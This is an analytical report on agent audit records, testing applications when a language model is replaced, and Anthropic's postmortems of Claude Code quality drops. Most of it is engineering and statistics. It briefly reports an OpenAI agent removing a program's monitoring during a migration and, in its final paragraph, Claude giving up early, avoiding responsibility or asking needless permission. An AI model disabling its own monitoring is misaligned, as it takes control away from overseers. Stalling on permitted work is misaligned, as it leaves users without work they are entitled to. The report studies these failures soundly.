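The existing collections of agent runs record the tool and the action, but they identify the object or the recipient in only some runs. In AgentDojo, for example, the recipient can be recovered in 38.8 percent of runs. The collections omit the time, the approval, the session, both states and the trust domain.

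With these fields, the shop could write rules that the earlier logs can't support, such as rejecting an approval that has expired or belongs to a different order. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agent records, likewise concludes that effective guardrails need records that link each action to authorised steps and trusted inputs.

However, the list has no field for an amount, even though the researchers want each approval tied to an exact payee and amount. A shop with a 42-dollar limit would have to add one. The researchers also argue that recording the fields adds little overhead because the software around the agent has all of them when it calls a tool. This is plausible for the time or the session, but the state after a refund exists only once the refund has gone through, and the shop may need an extra database query to read it. The study didn't measure the overhead.

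An approval field is not filled automatically. In a system like AgentDojo, where the user sends one message and the agent does the rest, it would be empty in every run.

A monitor is only as reliable as the records it reads, and it has to stay in place when the code around it changes. OpenAI reported in October that an agent migrating a program had removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

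## GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol: testing an application when its model is replaced

An application built on a commercial language model usually sends requests to the supplier's computers, and the supplier decides how long the model stays available. When the supplier retires the model, the company that built the application has to switch to another one, even if it wants to keep everything else the same. The prompts, the monitors and the code that reads the model's output were built around the old model's behavior, and the new model may behave differently.

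### What can break when only the model changes

A prompt can rely on behavior specific to the model it was written for. Tursio, a company whose software turns questions about business data into database queries, wrote its prompts for GPT-4-32k, and they passed every test on that model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same prompts passed 98 percent of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 percent on GPT-4.5-preview. One reason was that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally and infers less. When a user asked how something had developed "over time", GPT-4.1 left out the command that sorts the results, because the prompt had no instruction to sort and relied on the model to do so, which OpenAI had never guaranteed.

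An old instruction can also have too strong an effect on a new model. GPT-5.6 writes shorter answers than GPT-5.5 by default, so a prompt that still contains "Be concise" can make its answers too brief, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*.

The next layer at risk is the parser, the code that extracts data from the model's output. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes returned remarks such as "could not find" where Tursio's parser expected a query. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists many changes that affect code written for earlier models, and only some of them produce an error message:

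| Change in Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Effect on unchanged code | Error message? |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects requests that force the model to use a tool | The request fails | Yes |
| It reasons by default, unlike Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | The response can start with a block of reasoning, so code that expects text there breaks | Usually, from the application's own code |
| The same text takes about 30 percent more tokens than on Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | A length limit set for the old model can cut answers short | No |
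| Longer notes between tool calls arrive as reasoning blocks, which are empty by default | The user no longer sees the notes | No |
| The effort settings have a new scale | The same setting produces a different amount of reasoning | No |

Fixing an error can introduce a problem that is harder to notice. Suppose the shop's application forces the refund agent to look up the order before it does anything else. Sonnet 5.5 rejects that request. Anthropic recommends instead letting the model choose whether to call the tool, with an instruction in the prompt about when to use it. This removes the error, but the lookup now depends on the model following the instruction.

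Replacing a model can also change the effect of a numerical threshold. Suppose the shop has a model grade customers' evidence of damage from 0 to 3, and its code approves refunds from grade 2 upwards. If a new model grades more strictly, the shop will refuse more claims even though the threshold is the same. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied a similar task in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, in which models grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query. GPT-4o Mini gave the same grade as human assessors for 55.8 percent of passages in one collection and 60.3 percent in another. With the same prompt, its successor GPT-5 Mini matched the assessors for 35.6 and 38.7 percent. The same upgrade improved agreement in both collections when a different prompt split each judgement into smaller questions, so the effect of a new model also depends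 on the prompt.

Yu and colleagues write that GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0 percent of its predecessor's correct grades under the first prompt, but their agreement rates imply a larger loss. Agreement fell by at least 20 percentage points, and losing 28 percent of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades would have lowered it by at most 17. The 28.0 percent is presumably a share of all the passages, in which case GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of the correct grades.

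### Fifty runs per item

A team can find such losses by giving the old and new models the same tasks and comparing the results. One run per task isn't enough, because a model may answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) therefore ran every test item 50 times on each of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This allowed it to compare results across three upgrade paths, including the direct one from GPT-5.4 to Sol.

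They used 900 items from public benchmarks: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad mathematics problems from Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. Between 30 July and 13 August 2026 they collected 135,000 answers, changing only the model's name in the requests.

Take an item that the old model passes in 40 of 50 runs and the new one in 25. Xu and Wu apply three criteria to decide whether it has reliably become worse:

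1. **Fisher's exact test** gives the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference. The two models have 65 passes in 100 runs. If they were equally good, those 65 passes would fall randomly among the 100 runs, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 would occur with a probability p of about 0.003.
2. **Control of false discoveries** allows for the number of items. If 300 items had not changed at all, accepting everything with p below 0.05 could still produce about 15 false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the n values of p from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which p ≤ 0.05 × k/n, and accepts all items up to that rank. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted items to 5 percent or less. Among 300 items, a p of 0.003 is low enough if at least 19 items have values that low.
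3. **A minimum change of 20 percentage points** excludes differences that are real but small. The example falls from 80 to 50 percent, a loss of 30 points.

An item that also meets the second criterion counts as reliably worse. The choice of 20 points as the minimum makes little difference. Lowering it to 10 raises the share of IFBench items that changed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only from 19.7 to 21.7 percent. Depending on the comparison, 7.6 to 24.7 percent of items were inconclusive, so some real changes probably went uncounted.

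Xu and Wu also checked how many items would be classified as "changed" if the models did not differ. For each item, they pooled the 100 results, split them at random into two sets of 50, and repeated the classification as if each set came from one model. They did this 1,000 times. In every comparison, no items were classified as "changed" in at least 95% of the repetitions.

They conclude that every reported change lies above the noise, but the shuffling doesn't show this. When no item has changed, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reports one or more changes at most 5 percent of the time, so shuffling should produce a 95th percentile of zero. When many items have changed, the procedure can also report a few that haven't. At the 5 percent limit, about 23 of the 457 reported changes could be false. They also tested the models one after another, so a fault on OpenAI's servers during one model's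 test would look like a difference between models.

### Gains and losses behind the average

All nine comparisons contain both items that became reliably better and items that became reliably worse:

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
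| | Instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 points | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 points | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The largest average gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 45.7 percent for GPT-5.4 to 53.0 percent for GPT-5.5. The newer model did reliably better on 17 of the 100 problems but reliably worse on six. An application that depended on problems like those six would get worse after the upgrade, and a team that checked only the average would not find out until users reported it.

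Whether a new model is an improvement also depends on which model a team is replacing. In mathematics, Sol did better than GPT-5.4 but worse than GPT-5.5. A published comparison with the previous version may therefore not help a team that skipped that version much.

A single run per model would have been a poor guide to these changes. When Xu and Wu drew one run at random for each item and model, only 87 of the 202 reliable losses appeared as a change from a correct answer to a wrong one. The draw produced 175 such reversals in total. About half were not reliable losses, and eight were on items that had reliably improved.

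*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) had found much the same with small open models. In a comparison of two Llama versions, running each item once missed 42 percent of the reliable changes. Of the 329 changes that it showed, 83, or a quarter, were not reliable. The paper's summary describes these 83 as a quarter of all *unchanged* items, but the counts support a far lower rate of false alarms.

Fifty runs are expensive, and Cacioli suggests that three are enough to compare versions reliably. That may be true for a benchmark as a whole, but three runs can't establish that a particular item has changed. Even a fall from three passes to none gives p = 0.1 in Fisher's exact test. With five runs, a fall from five passes to none gives p = 0.008, but a fall from five to two could easily be chance. A team with a small budget could run everything a few times, then repeat only the items that seem to have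 changed and judge those by the new runs alone.

### When the answer is right but the format is wrong

IFBench's program checks each answer twice, once exactly as the model wrote it (strict scoring) and once after removing certain superficial formatting (loose scoring). Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring and 0.04 points lower under loose scoring.

Nearly all of the difference came from answers that failed only because of their format. Out of 15,000 answers per model, the number of these rose from 771 with GPT-5.5 to 1,352 with Sol, while the number that were wrong in other ways barely changed, from 4,528 to 4,534.

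Suppose the shop's program accepts only a refund record in a fixed data format, and the new model writes "Here is the record:" above it. A person would still find the right amount, but a strict parser would reject the answer and the customer would get no refund. For software like this, the strict score is the one that matters. If the parser can skip an extra line, the loose score is a better guide. Making the parser more tolerant may be easier than changing how the model formats its answers.

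However, something else may also have changed, even though the averages under loose scoring were equal. Xu and Wu classified individual items only under strict scoring, so gains and losses could cancel out under loose scoring too. Sol also wasn't worse at every format. The knowledge and mathematics tasks required only a final line with the answer. Sol broke this rule in 288 of 25,000 knowledge answers and in none of the 5,000 mathematics answers, slightly less often than GPT-5.5. The loss seems to be in the more unusual formats that IFBench asks for.

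### Why the percentages don't carry over to every application

Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models' scores could differ, since items that every model always passes or always fails can't reveal a difference. They tried 30 items from each of 11 candidates and kept a benchmark only if, on at least 35 percent of those items, one or more of the three models passed between 10 and 90 percent of the time. This excluded the widely used MMLU-Pro, where only two of the 30 items qualified.

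The share of changes would probably be smaller than the table shows for an application that mostly handles easy requests. It might be larger for one with long agent sessions, since a change at any step can affect the outcome. The tests were single questions without tools or a company's system prompt, and all three models came from OpenAI. The study shows that an average can include both gains and losses, but a team has to measure the size of both on its own tasks.

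### What developers did when models disappeared

Few developers seem to do so. For *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The search produced 5,139 matches, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down. Two people checked a sample of 300 and found that only 62 percent were real migrations, so Kim weighted the results to correct for false matches. An estimated 82 percent of migrations came after the shutdown date, and half of all the matched changes came more than 39 days after it.

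A migration dated after shutdown doesn't always mean that the application had broken. Among real migrations after shutdown, the reviewers classed 40 percent as repairs to a working service, 45 percent as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14 percent as tidying of model lists. Some developers may have stopped using the model earlier and cleaned up the code later. In other cases the application was idle, the supplier had not yet fully switched off the model, or the developer didn't mention the fault. About a third of all migrations (40 percent of 82 percent) were recognisable repairs after shutdown. Kim's summary that the late migrations came after the application had started failing is therefore too strong.

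Longer notice went along with earlier migration, though not consistently:

| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

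Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters. The estimate is less precise than it looks, because the many individual changes behind it come from only 13 retirements. Across those 13, the link between notice and lateness could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

The figure for the Assistants API, a service for building agents, also makes long notice look more effective than it was. The service shut down on 26 August 2026 and Kim's data end in September, so late migrations had five weeks at most to appear. On average, only 27 percent of late migrations appear within a month. If the same holds here, the 14 percent would eventually rise to about 37 percent, which is still much lower than for the Claude models. Developers also had to rewrite code to leave this service, instead of just changing a name, which may have made them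 plan ahead.

Requests to a retired model return an error, but in 14 of 180 real migrations (8 percent), the application's code caught the error and carried on, hiding the failure from users. These applications showed an apology as if the model had written it, returned an empty result or switched to demonstration data. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Such code is meant to keep a service running during a brief fault, but it delays the discovery of a permanent one.

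Only 4.5 percent of the commit messages mention an evaluation or regression suite. Developers may run tests without mentioning them, so the share of changes that were tested is probably higher. About 11 percent of the changes, possibly including some of the same ones, added a line of test or evaluation code. Most developers still seem to have changed little besides the model's name, since the typical migration of a simple application added six lines.

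### Fixed versions and their expiry dates

A team can avoid surprise upgrades by requesting a dated version of a model, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of a general name that the supplier can point to a newer model. The team can then test a successor while the old model keeps running. However, the supplier can still change the software around the model.

That version of GPT-5 is also temporary. OpenAI will shut down both it and the general name gpt-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the version's date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but it may withdraw a preview model with two weeks' notice. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

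Both companies announce retirements by email, but the message may go to someone who no longer works on the application. Kim found developers who learned of a retirement only from the error. OpenAI's list of models now includes a shutdown date that a program can read, so a team could set its build to fail some months before that date. Kim believes such a check would have prevented most of the late migrations, but has not tested this. Experience alone doesn't appear to make teams migrate on time. In 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73 percent of migrations were late the first time, and the same share were late afterwards.

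Some teams route their requests through a layer of code that can switch between suppliers. This makes the model's name easier to change, but teams that already had such a layer still made 70 percent of their changes after shutdown, compared with 72 percent for teams without one. Teams also can't use the layer to find out whether the new model's answers are as good.

### A frozen test suite

That requires a fixed set of test cases that the team runs on both models. Verint, a company that sells customer-service software, used one when Anthropic was about to retire Claude 3 Haiku, which powered a question-answering service with 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts et al., 2026) describes how Verint compared candidate replacements. The company immediately dropped two OpenAI models because they couldn't consistently produce the XML format that the product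 requires. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble, but adding examples of the format to the prompt solved it.

Verint used another language model to grade the answers, and people graded a sample to find out how often that model was wrong. On the company's own questions, the grader accepted 90.5 percent of correct answers but also 37.5 percent of incorrect ones. If c is a model's true share of correct answers, the grader therefore accepts

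0.905c + 0.375(1 − c) = 0.375 + 0.53c.

A rise of 5.3 points in accepted answers then corresponds to a rise of 10 points in correct ones. The company's statistical method makes this kind of correction and also accounts for both error rates coming from small samples. For Qwen3-32B, it estimated a gain of 9.8 points over Claude 3 Haiku, with a 90 percent interval from 4.2 to 16.2. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most uses.

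The correction works only if the team uses the same grader throughout and that grader makes the same kinds of mistakes with every candidate. If a team replaces the grader along with the model it is testing, either change may explain a different score, and the results of Yu and colleagues show how much a grader can change. Casey and colleagues compare only averages, so a team using their method could approve a model that fails on cases its predecessor handled well. Repeating each case, as Xu and Wu do, would address this.

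Testing tools can be discontinued too. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service to shut down on 30 November 2026, 11 days before GPT-5's shutdown, and advised users to move to another product. A team that used GPT-5 and kept its test cases only in Evals would have had to migrate its tests and its application at about the same time.

### Rewriting the prompts

If the suite finds losses, the team can try to adapt the prompts. Tripathi and colleagues did this for GPT-4.1 by spelling out what the old model had inferred. They expanded their short prompt for extracting filters from a question into a page with an exact output format, a rule for cases without a filter, and several worked examples. With the new prompts, Tursio passed all its tests again.

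That result shows that the team repaired the known failures. It is weaker evidence about new questions, because the developers had seen those failures when they rewrote the prompts. They knew this and built a second set of 110 questions based on real use, including rephrased versions and questions that had failed before. They say that this shortened a migration from a couple of months to a couple of weeks, but they don't report how the new prompts scored on the 110 questions.

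Verint tried five adapted prompts for Amazon's model Nova 2 Lite, some written by hand and some by automatic tools, and none was clearly better than the prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku. A prompt from Amazon's optimiser did 3.3 points worse on a public set of questions. Two prompts from another tool gained 6.6 and 8.0 points on Verint's own questions, partly by making the model decline to answer more often, but showed no gain on the public set. A team that had tested only on its own questions might have adopted one of these prompts.

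The two cases are compatible because Tursio's old prompt left things for the model to infer, while Verint's already contained strict rules about sources and format, so it probably relied less on one model's default behavior. Longer prompts are not a lasting solution, since rules that a team adds for one model may need to be removed for the next. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends removing repeated instructions and examples, and reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent in a sample of its own coding tests.

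A team that changes the model, the prompts and the code that reads the output all at once may not be able to tell which change made the results worse, so there is good reason to change one thing at a time. Under OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5*, a set of instructions for coding agents, the agent first replaces the model's name, keeps the reasoning setting and edits prompts only to address a specific risk. If the upgrade would require changes to tools or to the code that reads the output, the agent has to stop and report it.

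### Contracts and release gates

Test results protect users only if somebody acts on them before the new model goes live. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a three-part procedure. The team first writes contracts, which are measurable requirements for the application. It then groups the test cases by type of risk and sets up a gate that blocks any model that breaks a requirement in any group.

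For an assistant that writes program code, their example contract requires more than 95 percent of tests on database code to pass, every structured output to have the right format, and no output to violate the security rules. The model must meet each requirement separately, so a good average can't make up for a failure in one group. If the shop required new models to meet such a contract, a model that was better at answering customers but worse at writing refund records would not go live until someone had fixed the records.

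The evidence for the procedure is thin. Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts and ran each one by hand three to five times on seven Claude models through Anthropic's chat website. Database and login functions stayed fairly stable, while outputs in the JSON data format changed more. For example, one model wrapped them in extra data, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. These differences would affect a parser, but the researchers didn't use a gate to control a real update, and they acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition.

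In one case, a function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The researchers take this as a sign that Anthropic had changed something without notice, but with so few runs, chance could explain it just as well. If Anthropic did make a change, a gate would not have stopped it, because an unannounced change reaches the application before anyone can test it.

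Testing a requirement of 100 percent also takes more runs than it may seem. If a model produces the right format in 50 runs out of 50, the formula that *ScenicProver* uses for simulations gives a lower bound on its success rate of 0.05^(1/50), or 94.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The model could still fail about once in 17 requests. Showing a success rate of at least 99 percent at the same confidence takes 299 runs without a failure.

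A gate also can't reject every model that is worse at something. All nine of Xu and Wu's comparisons included reliable losses, so that rule would have blocked every upgrade. The team has to decide which losses it can accept. The shop might tolerate a less friendly greeting, but it could not tolerate a refund to the wrong card. Where a single failure is unacceptable, enforcing the rule in the tool's code is safer than relying on any model's test results.

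The old model will also stop working on a set date, whether or not the new one has passed the gate. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, about as long as Anthropic's minimum notice before retiring a model. A team that started on the day of the announcement and worked at that pace would have no time for a second attempt.

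## Claude's quality drops of 2025 and 2026: faults from separately made changes

A supplier can also change the software around a model that its customers already use. In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and less capable, although they had not switched models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the postmortem Anthropic published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the programming interface (API) through which other companies' applications use the same models.

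| Change | Start | End | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Caching fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The lower effort and the caching fault overlapped for 12 days. The length limit came six days after Anthropic fixed the caching fault, so the headline of InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* wrongly describes all three changes as overlapping. The complaints were still hard to separate because each change affected different sessions on a different schedule, and their combined effect looked to Anthropic like a broad, inconsistent decline.

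### Lower effort was a trade-off

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less waiting on most tasks. Anthropic therefore made medium the default and told users in a dialog how to change it. Most users kept the new default, but many complained about the results. On 7 April, Anthropic made high the default again.

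No two layers contradicted each other here. Claude Code requested medium effort and the model reasoned less, as Anthropic intended. Many users wanted a different balance between speed and quality, and some had missed the announcement. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended the setting on Hacker News under the name bcherny. One user replied that they had noticed the new default only when the quality fell, and had lost perhaps a day of work.

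### How one deletion became many

The caching fault involved three layers: Claude Code's management of the conversation, the API and the model. The model keeps no memory between requests, so each request has to contain the whole conversation. That normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, which shows why it made a particular edit.

Anthropic's servers cache the processed conversation so that they only have to process new text. After a long enough pause, they delete the cache and must process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. InfoQ reports an extreme example from Cherny, in which a conversation of 900,000 tokens is left idle for an hour. A single message would then use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

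Anthropic wanted to make such a return cheaper by removing old reasoning from the conversation at that moment. The cached copy was gone anyway, so the removal would not waste it. In practice, this happened:

1. The user returned after more than an hour and sent a message.
2. Claude Code attached an instruction to the request, telling the API to keep only the most recent reasoning.
3. The API removed the older reasoning before the conversation reached the model.
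4. Claude Code should have left the instruction out of later requests, but it attached it to every request until the program ended.
5. Each further message from the user therefore removed the reasoning that the model had produced since the one before.

It was worse if the user wrote something while the model was using tools. According to *Context editing*, Anthropic's documentation for this function, a message that contains only tool results continues the current turn, and any other user message starts a new one. With the setting that Claude Code used, a new turn clears the reasoning from all earlier turns. A message such as "please also update the tests" could therefore delete the reasoning behind the task in progress.

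Suppose the model has worked out that it must not edit a shared date function because the billing code depends on it. After the deletion, its context still contains the edits it has made, but not its reason for leaving that function alone. It may reach the same conclusion again, or it may edit the function.

The deletions also defeated their purpose, because removing reasoning changes the text from that point on. The cached copy then no longer matches, and the servers have to process the rest again. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected.

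Claude Code's code did not match its design, which was an error in one layer. The error caused harm only because the API correctly deleted the reasoning that each request specified, and the model needed that reasoning to continue its work. Any session with a break of more than an hour followed by at least two messages demonstrates the conflict.

A runtime monitor could have caught this. According to the current documentation, the API's response includes the number of turns of reasoning it has cleared. The monitor would check that Claude Code clears reasoning only in the first request after a long break, and the faulty version would have failed that check at the second message.

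### Why reviews, tests and staff use missed it

The change passed several reviews by people and by software, unit tests (which check one piece of code at a time), end-to-end tests of the whole product, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic gives only general reasons why the tests missed the fault. One test might confirm that Claude Code sends the instruction after an hour and another that the API obeys it, and both would pass despite the fault. To catch it, a tester would have to simulate the break, send two messages and inspect what the model receives. Similarly, a test of Gemini CLI's memory would have to save a preference and then trigger compaction.

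Staff were also using a different version of the product. Two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce. One was internal to Anthropic and involved message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic did not see it even when testing builds meant for the public. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

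Resumed sessions are common for some users, though Anthropic calls them a corner case and they may be rare in a test suite. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on one computer and estimated that more prompts went to old sessions than to recently started ones.

Cache monitoring might also have given a warning. In February, Willison (2026) had quoted the Claude Code team as saying that it runs alerts on the share of requests served from the cache and treats a low share as an incident. The caching fault lowered that share for the affected sessions, but the average may have barely changed if resumed sessions were a small part of all traffic. Anthropic has not said whether an alert went off.

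### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor. To prepare for its release, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the instruction with the model on 16 April.

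During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests and used ablation, which involves testing the complete prompt, then deleting one line and testing again. If the score rises, the line was doing harm. One evaluation showed that the length limit had lowered results by 3 percent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

This method can find faults that comparing texts can't. Mason searched an earlier Claude Code prompt for conflicting instructions, but a length limit can be compatible with every other line and still make the model worse at programming.

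A loss of this size is easy to miss. If a model passes 80 percent of tasks with one prompt and 77 percent with another, a team needs about 2,900 independent runs with each prompt to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Running the same tasks repeatedly under both prompts, as Xu and Wu did with different models, would make the comparison more sensitive.

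Anthropic has not published the number of tasks or runs, or said whether the 3 percent drop is relative or in percentage points. A team that removes many lines and runs many evaluations will see some drops by chance. This drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and removing the line had little downside, so it was reasonable to act on this evidence.

Removing lines one at a time can also miss harmful lines. According to Anthropic, the instruction reduced quality in combination with other prompt changes. If either of two lines is enough to cause the whole loss, deleting only one changes nothing, so both would seem harmless. Removing lines in pairs would reveal their effect, but it takes far more runs.

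InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user found the instructions on length still in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. But the phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", differ from the numerical limit in the postmortem, and may well belong to other requests for brevity that Anthropic never promised to remove. InfoQ takes the success of the user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the workaround countered five habits at once, including a failure to reread source material, so we can't tell whether longer answers were the reason it worked.

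### A code review with hindsight

Anthropic also ran its automated Code Review tool on the code changes that had introduced the caching fault, to test whether the tool could have caught it. With access to all the repositories needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the fault and Opus 4.6 did not.

It makes sense that several repositories are needed to find a fault that lies between two layers. A reviewer who sees only Claude Code's side can't easily tell what the API will do with an instruction it receives repeatedly. DCIChecker had a similar limitation, since it didn't read the libraries that a tool called.

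Still, this test covered only one known fault. The people who ran it knew which changes to examine and which repositories mattered, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms there were. It also doesn't report how Opus 4.7 did without the extra repositories, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from them and how much from the newer model. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the fault was released.

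### September 2025: faults in the serving software

Users had made similar complaints the summer before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes them to three faults in the serving software, which runs the models and distributes requests among servers.

One fault sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August 2025, 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations, and the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load sent more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The team did not at first connect the surge in complaints with this routine change.

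About 30 percent of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even at an error rate of 0.8 percent per request, a user would have a 30 percent chance of at least one misrouted message after about 44 requests, if requests were independent. They were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others had no trouble, which made their reports contradictory.

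Another fault, a wrong setting on some servers, occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so an English answer might suddenly contain Thai characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters.

The third case contains a contradiction in the strict sense. When a model writes, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one of the most likely. Anthropic's models calculated these probabilities as 16-bit numbers. The compiler, which translates the software into instructions for Google's TPU chips, could convert some operations to more precise 32-bit numbers because they run faster on that hardware. Different operations then produced different results for which token was most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes left out of the selection.

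In a simplified example with invented numbers, the most probable token has a probability of 0.4013, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. One operation computes the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4013. The next operation keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it reads the 16-bit numbers. It therefore compares 0.4004 with 0.4013 and discards the most probable token.

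The compiler and the token-selection code were each correct by their own rules. The compiler's default setting allows extra precision, and Anthropic concluded that the compiler had behaved as expected. The token-selection code assumed that all its operations used the same precision, but nothing guaranteed this.

Anthropic had noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to remove the underlying disagreement and took out the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. Removing it exposed users to a different fault that the workaround had been hiding. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain combinations of settings.

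The approximate method's errors were hard to reproduce because its results changed depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It then switched to an exact method and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of speed.

### Remedies and staged rollouts

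In September 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. Six months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce what users were reporting. The new faults were in a different layer, the product built on top of the API, and the remedies of April 2026 are aimed mostly at that layer:

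- More staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of tests on each model, and ablations will continue.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Changes written for one model will apply only to that model.
- Code Review will be able to read additional repositories, and customers will get the improved version.
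- Changes that might make the product less intelligent will get a waiting period, more tests and a gradual rollout.

Not all of these measures would have helped with the faults that prompted them. Limiting the length instruction to Opus 4.7 would have protected the two older models, but Opus 4.7 also did worse with it. Staff using the public version might still have missed the caching fault, because the display change hid it there too. Testing every prompt change does directly address the problem with the length instruction, provided the tests include the kind of task on which the models did worse.

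In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small group of users and extends it to more only if no problems appear. This can separate the effects of changes made at about the same time, because some users have one change but not the other. Anthropic already used staged rollouts for changes to its serving software in 2025, but they didn't catch the faults. A small group produces few sessions, so a small loss of quality can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

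Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes how Anthropic's engineers merged more than 3,000 changes to the Claude website and desktop app in two weeks of August 2026. Claude wrote the fixes, and people approved them. The engineers put risky changes behind feature flags, which are switches that turn each change on or off separately, and released the riskiest ones to employees first. Anthropic says no change caused an incident for customers or had to be withdrawn.

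That record is encouraging, but the engineers were aiming for speed, which is far easier to measure than the quality of answers. For one check, they replaced noisy timings with an exact count of processor instructions and rejected any change that raised that count. Nobody has an equally exact measure of how well a model programs. A slight decline in answer quality might also never be recorded as an incident.

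The engineers added nearly 200 flags, and any two could interact, as the display experiment did with the caching fault. Removing flags quickly limits the number of possible combinations, and the team had removed more than half of the flags by the end of the two weeks.

### Checking Anthropic's account against outside evidence

The most detailed outside evidence on the decline of 2026 comes from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. Laurenzo's audit, which InfoQ describes, covered 6,852 Claude Code session files with 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. It found that Claude was reasoning less and had shifted to editing code straight away instead of studying it first. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* also reports that cases in which Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for needless permission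 rose from zero in early March to about ten a day afterwards.

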